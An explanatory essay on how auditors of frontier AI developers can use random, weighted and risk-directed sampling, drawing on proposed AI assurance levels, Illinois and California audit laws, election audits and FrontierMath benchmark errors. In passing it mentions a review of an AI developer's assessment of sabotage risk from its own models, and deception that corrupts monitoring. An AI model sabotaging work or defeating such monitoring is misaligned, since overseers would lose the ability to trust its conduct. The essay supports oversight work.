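# Audit by Sampling: What Partial Checks Can Establish about AI Development and Evaluation

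## What auditors of AI developers examine, and why they see only part of it

Audit by sampling means examining some items from a larger body of records, products or activities to reach a conclusion about the whole. Financial auditors do this when they check a few hundred invoices out of a million, as do factory inspectors with batches of goods and election officials with paper ballots. Outside organisations have recently begun to examine how frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test and secure those models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028.

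*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits in detail. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of the practice and a stake in its growth. The paper defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Assurance is the justified confidence that people who cannot examine the organisation themselves can have in the auditor's conclusion.

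### The records behind one claim

Suppose a developer announces: "We tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release." Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as writing working cyberattacks or guiding someone towards a biological weapon. An auditor who wants to confirm the sentence has at least five kinds of record to look at:

- evaluations: the tests themselves, with their questions, settings and scores, and the evaluation harness, which is the software that runs a model through them;
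- logs: the transcripts and machine records of each test, which can run to many thousands for a single model;
- training runs: the history of how each version of a model came about, since a test of an early version does not cover one that the company went on training;
- release decisions: the checklists, minutes and sign-offs from which an auditor can tell who had seen the results when the model went out;
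- exceptions: the cases in which staff waived, shortened or postponed a test, and the reasons they gave.

Nobody can check the claim until "model" and "release" are defined. Frontier developers rarely have just one model. Brundage and colleagues describe portfolios that include saved intermediate versions, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. "Release" may mean only sale to the public, or it may also include the start of use by the company's own engineers. A company that counts only public launches has far fewer releases to account for. The Illinois Act calls for developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model and before they "use it extensively internally".

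Statisticians and financial auditors have a vocabulary for these choices. The population is every item the claim covers, here every release in a given year. The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws, such as the company's own release register. An item missing from the frame cannot be selected. The sampling unit is the item the auditor draws and checks, here one release with its test records. A defect is an item that departs from what the company claims or the standard requires, such as a release without a completed test. Applying these terms to an AI company's records is an inference from older fields. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for assessing AI as still nascent, and no convention settles what the population or the unit should be.

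Suppose a company releases 60 model versions in a year, its register lists 50 of them, and an auditor draws 10 from the register. The population is 60, the frame is 50 and the sample is 10. If the 10 unlisted versions are untested adaptations for single customers, the auditor could check all 50 listed versions, find that each was properly tested, and still endorse a false claim that the company tested every version it released.

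The sampling unit depends on the claim. To check "we tested every model", an auditor would naturally sample releases. To check "we ran each evaluation as our policy describes", the auditor would sample evaluations, and to check "the model refused dangerous requests", individual transcripts. Smaller units can raise the number of items from dozens to millions, but ten thousand transcripts from one evaluation still cover only one evaluation. The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a defect. A test that staff finished the day after launch, or ran on the previous version, could be counted either way, and an auditor who decides after seeing the results can choose the definition that gives a preferred count.

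One untested release is enough to disprove the claim that every release was tested, but an auditor can prove it only by checking them all. If a sample contains no untested releases, it supports only the weaker claim that untested releases are rare. How rare the auditor can conclude they are depends on the size of the sample and how the auditor chose it.

Auditors choose what to examine in three main ways. In random selection, the auditor draws items from the frame by chance, with a known probability for each. In risk-directed selection, the auditor examines the items that seem most likely to be defective, or that would do the most harm if they were. In rotation, the auditor examines different functions in depth in successive audits, perhaps security one year and release decisions the next, until the cycle has covered them all. Automated monitoring and embedded evaluators (outside assessors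 who work inside the company) would let auditors see more as it happens and rely less on selection.

### Checking the model and checking the process

An auditor can check the claim about dangerous capabilities in two ways. One is to get access to the model and run independent evaluations of what it can do. The other is to examine how the company produced its own evidence. Here the auditor checks whether the test took place, whether it was run on the released version before the decision to release it, and whether the people who made that decision had the results at the time.

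The two checks can give different answers. If a company releases a harmless model without testing it, an auditor who checks the model will find nothing wrong, even though the company's claim is false. A company may also follow its procedure exactly, using a test too weak to reveal something the model can do. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the procedure will then pass the company.

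A finding about one model applies only to that model, and may stop holding when the company changes the surrounding software. A finding about a process can apply to every model that went through it, which makes process checks attractive to an auditor with little time. But this works only if the company also followed the process for the models the auditor didn't examine. If staff apply a release checklist to the flagship product but skip it for customer versions, the checklist will look sound to an auditor who samples only flagship products.

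Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. One form, which they call portfolio blindness, occurs when an audit establishes that the best-known system is well controlled but misses a riskier one elsewhere. Another, configuration drift, occurs when the auditor examines a model with one set of filters, tools and instructions while customers use it with another. They propose making the company as a whole the main object of the audit. The lead auditor would combine findings on models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, which includes how decisions get made and the habits of the staff who make them. Hardware matters because unexplained computing time may point to an unlisted training run.

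Existing practice is far from this. In the same paper's survey of the field as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few received early or privileged access. They concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, tend to do, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. Their assessments covered systems at a single point in time, and developers frequently updated the systems afterwards without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

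Some of these limits exist because the companies control access, and outside evaluation depends mostly on confidential contracts and goodwill. Others would remain even if a developer cooperated fully. Privacy law restricts who may read certain training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information. Model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are valuable, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Audits also take up the time of both the company's staff and the auditor's, so how much an auditor sees depends partly on how much work someone is willing to pay for.

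### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries usually state their conclusions about a claim at one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and typically reports having found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong. The stronger level, reasonable assurance, requires enough evidence to state positively that the claim holds in all important respects, though it still falls short of certainty.

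Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. At higher levels, auditors get more access and time, and rely less on the company's word. Audits at the lower two levels aim mainly to catch error and carelessness, while those at the upper two also aim to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues offer the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty".

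| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
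| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; interviews across departments | About $1 million or more | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
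| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in long-used cryptography |

Audits at AAL-1 are already being done. The paper lists as one of the first examples a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report in which the developer Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. At this level the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them and can draw conclusions about one system. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a given ability. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit.

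AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet achievable in January 2026. The authors thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where one government must be able to trust a finding about another that has a strong incentive to cheat. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

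That recommendation makes AAL-2 the most important level for the next few years, and it is also the level where auditors rely most on sampling. The auditors spend months at the company. They review release checklists, records of escalated concerns and decision records, and they interview staff to learn how closely actual decisions match the written policy. They receive subsets of the training data and can remove the system's safeguards to examine the underlying model. They use statistical signatures to check that the model they are examining is the one customers get. They also rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations to verify that staff conducted them as described.

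If scores fail to reproduce in such a rerun, the auditor has found carelessness or worse. The paper also lists cherry-picking, in which a company publishes its favourable results and shelves the others, among the problems AAL-2 can detect. But an auditor has a chance of finding the shelved results only when sampling from a complete list of evaluation runs, rather than from the published ones. A rerun also has the weaknesses of the original, so a test that was too easy to reveal a danger the first time will miss it again.

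Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-2 cannot detect problems in systems or processes outside the sample, and that its auditors "assume sampled areas are representative" and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A finding about ten releases can be extended to all sixty only if the ten are representative, and nothing in the description of AAL-2 ensures that they are. The description gives no sample size, no method for drawing the sample and no defect rate at which the auditor should withhold approval. It lists samples of logs among the things the company makes available, but doesn't indicate whether the company or the auditor picks them. A random draw from a list checked for completeness would give the assumption some support, but it has none if the auditor accepts whatever the company finds convenient to hand over.

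The paper's own example of an AAL-2 conclusion shows how easily an audit report can omit the audit's limits. The auditors state that they reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for "this deployment". The second claim covers only one deployment, but the first reads as though the auditors reproduced all the evaluations, when the method is to reproduce a sample of them.

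The paper later explicitly suggests random sampling as a safeguard for the highest levels of assurance. Sampling logs and records that trace a model's origins would be one way to discover whether a company has withheld something. Sampling therefore still has a role as access widens, since permission to look at anything doesn't mean that an AAL-3 auditor looks at everything.

### What the law requires

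Most rules that now apply to frontier developers require them to assess their own risks and publish the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's amended RAISE Act and parts of the European Union's AI Act this way. These laws typically require risk assessments, published reports on each model, governance frameworks and incident reports. Illinois requires a yearly audit, a duty that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The three state laws still share a template, and Illinois closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

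The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more risks than the state laws. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partially covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security. Covering more risks makes more records relevant to an audit, but it does not determine what share of them an outsider must inspect.

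California passed two further acts in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI systems. It expressly states that developers do not have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The trade association BSA welcomed the August 24 amendments that made this clear. SB 813 does not mention sampling, but it directs the agency to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing professional standards for audit and assurance, which could bring rules on sampling into AI audits.

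The second act sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and from that date bars anyone not on it from offering, selling or conducting an audit of compliance with state law. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes duties of independence and reporting but gives no rule on how much of a company an auditor must examine. Virginia's legislators have so far only ordered a study of how the state might license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

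The exception is Illinois, where SB 315 became law in July 2026. It requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, such a developer must retain an independent third party to audit it every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

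The audit checks whether a developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to issue a report summarising its risk assessments with each new model, to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and to make no materially false statement about any of this. The announcement about dangerous capabilities would fall within the audit's scope, at least where the tests concern catastrophic risk. Much of the audit compares the company's conduct with its own framework, so it is mainly a check on process. The Act does not direct the auditor to test any model.

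The Illinois General Assembly specified little about audit method. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the task, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", list material deviations and assess internal controls in detail. The audit provision does not mention sampling, set an assurance level or a minimum share of records, or define "substantially" numerically, so an engagement close to AAL-1 and one close to AAL-2 might both satisfy it. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, which has long-established rules for samples. Regulators and auditors have yet to settle whether the phrase makes those rules apply to audits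 of AI developers. The report must also set out "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed", and the developer must publish it, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders will have to rely on this published version to learn which records the auditors examined and how they chose them.

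## The case for random samples

An auditor who checks ten of a company's sixty releases and finds that all ten went through the required tests has direct evidence about only those ten. Statistical auditors, who add probability theory to professional judgement, hold that the auditor can measure how well the finding applies to the other fifty only if the ten were chosen at random.

Suppose the company's register lists all 60 versions and that three of them were released untested. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is 43%. Because the draw is random, that figure is the same whether the untested versions came from one careless team or from several, and whether staff skipped the tests by mistake or on purpose. If the auditor instead picks ten that look typical, or ten that look risky, the chance may be higher or lower, but nobody can calculate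 it because nobody knows how likely this auditor was to pick any of those three.

Financial auditing rules make this distinction. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of an international standard, defines statistical sampling as selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the results. In non-statistical sampling, the auditor uses judgement to choose items that seem typical of the population. Both methods carry sampling risk, the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from the one that the same checks on the whole population would have produced. The auditor can quantify this risk only with a statistical sample.

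Some methods that feel random fail this test. In haphazard selection, which IAASA rules out for statistical sampling, the auditor picks items without any system and may avoid files that are hard to find, or always skip the first entry on a page. In block selection, the auditor takes a run of neighbouring items, such as every transcript from one afternoon. Neighbours tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere, so a block rarely supports a conclusion about the whole. Taking every fiftieth item from a random starting point usually works, unless the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval.

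The standards don't go as far as the statisticians. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that regulates auditors of listed companies, accepts that either statistical or non-statistical sampling can provide sufficient evidence. So even if regulators decide that the Illinois phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" includes such rules, an auditor of an AI developer might still be free to choose a sample by judgement. That would not save work, because the PCAOB expects a proper non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. The auditor would mainly save the cost of training and design, without being able to measure the sampling risk.

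Financial auditors can often accept that loss because they can draw on earlier audits and a good understanding of the business. Auditors of AI developers have far less experience of how often staff skip a test or misreport a score, so they have less reason to trust their sense of what is typical. This is an argument by analogy, but it suggests that random selection would be more useful in AI audits than in financial ones.

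Current practice in AI is different. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how outside assessors rerun evaluations by the forum's members. Assessors sometimes repeat an entire set of tests when the risks are high and resources allow. More commonly, they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold at which the company would have to act. This is a sensible way to look for the errors that would matter most, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the error rate among the results that nobody reran.

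### How many clean items an auditor needs

In the simplest statistical plan, the auditor draws a random sample and supports the claim only if every item is sound. Let p be the share of defective items in the population. A randomly drawn item is sound with probability 1 − p, so if the population is large, n randomly drawn items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n.

The auditor then sets p at the tolerable rate, the highest share of defects at which the claim would still be acceptable, and makes n large enough that an all-clean sample would be improbable at that rate. The confidence level fixes how improbable. It is the chance that the plan exposes a defect rate as high as that. The sample size must satisfy:

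(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

For a tolerable rate of 5% and a confidence level of 95%, the right-hand side is 0.05. The left-hand side is 0.051 with 58 items, which is slightly too high, and 0.048 with 59. So 59 clean items support the claim that fewer than 5% are defective. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 2,995 clean items. At 95% confidence, the number needed is close to 3 divided by the tolerable rate.

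The PCAOB gives almost the same example. An auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations (its word for departures from a prescribed control) may conclude that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5% is acceptably low. By the formula, the chance of drawing such a sample from a population with a deviation rate of exactly 5% is 4.6%.

The 95% figure describes the sampling plan. If at least 5% of the items were defective, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. The figure is not the probability that this company's defect rate is below 5%. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also need to estimate, before sampling, how likely different defect rates were. A clean sample does not show that defects are absent either, since 59 random draws would come out clean 55% of the time if 1% of the items were defective.

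The formula does not include the size of the population, and IAASA likewise lists population size as having a negligible effect once the population is large. An auditor needs 59 transcripts to support the 5% claim whether the company holds ten thousand or ten million. This makes random sampling attractive for logs, since no person could read more than a tiny share of them. However, the calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent, and related transcripts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

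Lowering the tolerable rate usually enlarges the sample far more than raising the confidence level does. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at a 5% tolerable rate increases the sample from 59 items to 90. Going from a 5% rate to a 0.1% rate at the same confidence level makes the sample about fifty times as large. An auditor who reports "99% confidence" without giving the tolerable rate has therefore told readers little about how strict the check was.

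### Short lists

Many of the things an AI auditor might sample are few in number. A company may have 60 releases, 40 evaluations of one model or a dozen departments. When the auditor draws from a short list without putting items back, each sound item drawn leaves a higher share of defects among those that remain, and the simple formula no longer holds exactly. If a list has N items, of which D are defective, the chance that n random draws are all sound is the number of ways to choose n sound items divided by the number of ways to choose any n items:

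C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a company ran 40 evaluations on a model, and an auditor reruns eight of them, chosen at random. If one of the 40 is bad, the auditor has an 8/40, or 20%, chance of picking it. If four are bad, the auditor misses them all only if all four are among the 32 that aren't rerun. The chance of that is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37, or 39%, so the auditor has a 61% chance of picking at least one bad evaluation.

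To have 95% confidence of catching at least one of the four bad evaluations, the auditor must rerun 21. This is somewhat fewer than the 29 given by the large-population formula, because the list is short. If only one evaluation is bad, the auditor must rerun 38 of the 40 for the same confidence, so rerunning all of them would add little work. Large samples are also needed for the 60 releases, three of which are untested. Ten draws have a 43% chance of including at least one untested version, and 95% confidence takes 38 draws.

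IAASA acknowledges in its standards that sampling may be less efficient than other ways of getting evidence when the population is small. The statistical case for sampling is therefore much stronger for transcripts, which are numerous, than for releases, training runs or departments. An auditor who has a short list and cannot tolerate even one failure has to check every item or find other evidence.

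An auditor may also be unable to examine an item in the sample. The Frontier Model Forum observes that rerunning an evaluation properly may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often hard to obtain. In tests of whether a company followed its controls, IAASA requires auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can apply neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative, for example because documentation has been lost. Under this rule, an AI evaluation would count as a deviation if the company had deleted the model version or lost the prompts, unless the auditor could confirm the result another way. The auditor may draw a replacement only if the check does not apply to the item at all, as with a correctly voided cheque or perhaps an evaluation cancelled before it began.

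### Defects the auditor does not recognise

So far the arithmetic has assumed that an auditor who draws a defective item sees that it is defective. Call the chance of this the recognition probability, q. A single random draw then exposes a defect with probability p × q, the chance of drawing a defective item multiplied by the chance of recognising it. The rule for a clean sample from a large population becomes:

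(1 − pq)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

Reducing q by a given proportion has the same effect as reducing the defect rate by that proportion. The table gives the number of clean items the auditor needs for 95% confidence.

| Tolerable rate | Auditor recognises every defect (q = 1) | Half of them (q = 0.5) | One in ten (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
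| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If q is zero, then pq is zero and the left-hand side equals 1 for every n, so no sample is large enough. Financial auditors call this kind of failure non-sampling risk. In the version of its standard that applies until December 15, 2026, the PCAOB notes that auditors may fail to recognise misstatements in the documents they examine, which would make the procedure ineffective even if they examined every item.

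If reruns don't always detect bad evaluations, even rerunning every evaluation on a short list can leave less than a 95% chance of finding a problem. Suppose four of 40 evaluations are bad, and a rerun detects each bad one with probability one half. Rerunning eight then finds a problem 35% of the time, compared with 61% if detection were perfect. Rerunning all 40 raises this only to 94%. If just one evaluation is bad, rerunning all 40 finds it half the time.

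The formula also assumes that the auditor has an independent chance of recognizing each defective item. That is reasonable if the auditor misses defects because of fatigue or haste, but not if recognizing every defect requires the same piece of knowledge and the auditor lacks it. An auditor who has a 50% chance of knowing about a certain flaw in a scoring program will catch it at most 50% of the time, whether the sample contains 119 items or 10,000. In that case, a second auditor with a different background would help more than a larger sample.

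The PCAOB considers that auditors can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level through planning, supervision and sound professional practice. This is plausible for invoices, where the auditor can usually compare an amount with a receipt. AI evaluations often have no such simple comparison. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier models do not respond identically each time, so some variation in scores is unavoidable. Suppose a company reports a score of 51% on a test and the auditor's rerun produces 47%. The gap could be due to chance, or staff could have run the test under more favourable settings than they described. Tolerating wide differences lowers q, but tolerating only narrow ones will lead the auditor to accuse honest staff. Auditors could estimate q by mixing items with known faults into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

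### Evidence from outside the sample

Auditors seldom rely on a sample alone, and they can accept a smaller one if other evidence points the same way. The PCAOB expresses this in a formula known as the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR, audit risk, is the chance the auditor is willing to take that an important error escapes the whole audit. IR, inherent risk, measures how prone the claim is to such an error if the company has no controls. CR, control risk, is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error. AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. TD is the risk of missing it in the detailed test of individual items, which is where auditors usually use sampling.

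The auditor sets AR, judges IR, CR and AP, and solves for TD. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% audit risk, puts inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and expects the company's controls to miss half of errors and other procedures to miss 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, so the sample may fail to detect the errors a third of the time. Under the zero-defect rule with a 5% tolerable rate, this would cut the sample from 59 items to 22. If the company has no useful controls and the auditor has no other evidence, TD stays at 5% and the sample stays at 59. If the controls miss only 10% of errors and the other procedures miss 30%, the combined risk is already 3%, below the accepted 5%, and the auditor may not need the detailed test at all.

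An AI auditor could adapt the model to the claim that staff ran every evaluation as company policy describes. Control risk would be the chance that the company's internal reviewers miss a departure from the policy. AP might be the chance that the auditor misses it when comparing computing records with the testing schedule, and TD the chance that rerunning a sample of evaluations does not reveal it. This adaptation is an inference from financial auditing, and its inputs would be little more than guesses until auditors have a record of what goes wrong. Even for financial audits, the PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid that leaves out some of the factors involved.

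Multiplying the risks is safe only if the auditor estimates each one for the errors that got past the previous step. Suppose company reviewers miss 50% of errors and the auditor's comparison misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, 15% of errors get past both checks. If both checks depend on the same faulty log, the reviewers could also have missed every error the auditor misses, and 30% would get past both. The sample would then need 35 items instead of 22. The model also assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible, which means setting q at 1.

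A developer's description of its controls is not enough to justify the smaller sample. IAASA requires auditors to test any controls they intend to rely on, and the more they rely on them, the more control records they must sample.

### Weighting the draw by exposure

If every release has an equal chance of being drawn, a model with a hundred million users is no more likely to be checked than one built for a single customer. Financial auditors face the same problem with large and small invoices, and can use monetary-unit sampling to address it. They draw individual euros or dollars at random from the total and examine the invoice or account that contains each one. An account of €700,000 in a total of €1 million has a 70% chance of selection on each draw, and an account of €10,000 has a 1% chance. The auditor can then draw a conclusion about how much of the total money is in faulty accounts,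 rather than how many accounts are faulty.

IAASA and the PCAOB describe this technique, or the more general one of sampling in proportion to size, for financial records. An auditor could adapt it to AI by drawing training runs in proportion to the computing power they used, or releases in proportion to their number of users or conversations.

Suppose one flagship model accounts for 70% of a company's usage, nine other products together account for 28%, and fifty customer versions account for the remaining 2%. Ten equal-chance draws from the sixty releases would include the flagship 17% of the time. Ten draws weighted by usage would almost certainly include it but would have only an 18% chance of including at least one customer version.

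Weighted draws can also save a great deal of work. In 59 draws, the auditor would pick the flagship about 41 times but would need to check it only once. On average, the 59 draws would include about ten different releases. If all of these proved sound, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that defective releases account for less than 5% of usage. That helps in judging what ordinary users experience, but it could be true even if the company had tested none of its fifty customer versions. An auditor who wants to support the claim "we tested every model" should therefore not weight by usage alone.

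Usage is also a poor measure of danger for some systems. An internal research model may have only a few hundred users but wide permissions over the company's computers. Weighting by compute would give such a model more weight if it took a lot of compute to train, but would give little weight to a small modification that removed its safeguards. Any weight also depends on the company's records, and an item with a recorded weight of zero can never be drawn.

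Auditors deal with part of this problem by splitting the population. The PCAOB directs them to examine every item for which they consider no sampling risk acceptable, and to sample from the rest. In an AI audit, that could mean checking the flagship model and every model with unusual permissions, then sampling the others at random. IAASA adds that auditors may extend results from one group only to that group, so finding no problems in ten important models would not support a conclusion about the fifty minor ones.

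### Why random samples work for elections

Election officials use random samples to check whether the reported winner won. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, call the risk-limiting audit the gold standard for this purpose. Officials draw paper ballots at random, read them by eye, and continue until they have strong evidence for the reported result. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. They set a risk limit in advance, perhaps 5%, as the greatest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected.

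The most efficient method compares individual ballots with the voting machine's record of how it read each one. Suppose the winner led by 1% of the ballots cast. Each ballot the machine credited to the winner instead of the loser added two votes to the lead, so at least one ballot in 200 must be wrong if the winner did not really win. The tolerable rate is therefore 0.5%, and the zero-defect rule gives a sample of 598. Working audits need more, probably in part because they must allow for a few harmless discrepancies. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites a figure of about 1,200 ballots for Connecticut, where voters cast some 1.7 million in 2024. If auditors there compared totals for whole batches instead, they would have to read more than 500,000 ballots for the same margin and risk limit.

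Such a strong conclusion from so few ballots depends on conditions outside the mathematics. One is a record that officials can trust. Paper ballots show what voters chose even if the counting software is faulty or corrupt. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) warns that a risk-limiting audit generally cannot detect an unreliable paper trail, and recommends a separate audit of how officials have stored and accounted for the ballots. Bañuelos and Stark call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there isn't strong evidence that the paper trail is reliable.

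Officials also need to know how many ballots exist and where they are. They keep a ballot manifest, which lists each container and the number of ballots in it, and use it as the sampling frame. Errors in the manifest about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the guarantee. In the model of Fuller and colleagues, compiling an accurate manifest takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

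Bañuelos and Stark found a way for audits to tolerate some errors in the manifest. Suppose it lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that voters cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw random numbers between 1 and 24,000. If they cannot find the ballot for a number, they treat it as the ballot most damaging to the reported winner. They need a firm upper limit on the total, but they don't need to know how many ballots are missing. Similarly, if an AI auditor had a register of 50 releases and independent evidence that the company had made at most 60, the auditor could draw numbers between 1 and 60 and count each draw above 50 as an untested release.

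The check on each ballot is also nearly unambiguous, because a person can look at the paper and see which candidate the voter marked. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), a hand count of the paper record is generally the legal standard for the true outcome. The recognition probability is therefore close to 1.

AI developers currently meet few of these conditions. The company's own software writes the logs that an auditor samples, so a fault or deliberate change in that software can alter both the behaviour and the record of it. Experts can disagree on whether a transcript contains dangerous help. Auditors also have no winning margin from which to work out a tolerable defect rate, so somebody has to decide how many untested releases or dangerous answers are too many.

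### The faulty problems in FrontierMath

A June 2026 correction to the FrontierMath benchmark shows how much a small random sample can find when defects are common. FrontierMath is a standard set of test questions that measures how well AI models do advanced mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it, and OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions, but the second version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

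The errors were spread fairly evenly across difficulty levels. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest tier (38%). According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were small but critical. After the correction, all the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar. The old scores had therefore understated the models' absolute ability. In a test for dangerous capabilities, errors of this kind could make a model look safer than it is.

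Ten problems drawn at random from the original set would have included at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time, and six would have done so at least 95% of the time. But if all ten had been clean, that would have supported only the claim that fewer than 26% of the set was faulty. A sample of this size is therefore enough to show that a benchmark is very bad, but too small to show that it is good.

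These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty problem they check, but faults in FrontierMath problems are very hard to recognise. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who recognised only one in ten of the faulty problems they checked would have a 35% chance of finding a fault in a sample of ten, and would need to check 70 problems to raise that chance to 95%. A reviewer who recognised half of them would have a 91% chance with ten problems.

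Much of the work in Epoch's own review was recognizing errors. On May 11, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the problems thoroughly. The final release reported errors in 42% of the problems. These figures don't give a reliable value for q, because the review was still under way in May and the two announcements may have counted different kinds of error.

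An auditor who only reran a model on the old FrontierMath would have missed the errors, because the scoring program would have used the same faulty answer key. To find them, the auditor would have had to sample individual problems and ask a mathematician to solve each one independently.

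## The case for risk-directed audits that rotate through functions

Random sampling works best on long lists of similar items. A frontier developer has only a few functions, such as model evaluation, incident response and the protection of model weights, and they are very different from one another. An auditor who picks incident response at random and finds it in good order has learned almost nothing about whether an intruder could copy the weights.

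Internal auditors choose what to examine by risk because they think functions differ so much in the harm they could cause that giving each an equal chance of being audited wastes effort. They work for the organisation they audit, or under contract to it, and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine.

Suppose a company has 12 functions. Three each have a 30% chance of containing a serious defect, and the other nine each have a 5% chance. On average, 1.35 functions are defective, with 0.9 among the risky three and 0.45 among the rest. An auditor with time for three thorough audits will examine an average of 0.34 defective functions by picking at random and 0.9 by picking the risky three, nearly three times as many.

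If the auditor makes the same choice every year, though, nobody ever examines the other nine functions, which account for a third of the expected defects. An auditor who never examines a function is also unlikely to find out if its rating is wrong. Rotation limits both problems by giving every function a date by which someone must examine it.

### Building an audit plan

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such planning could work at an AI developer. The paper draws on the methods of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, and its examples are illustrations rather than records from a real company. An outside auditor working under a law like the Illinois Act could plan in much the same way.

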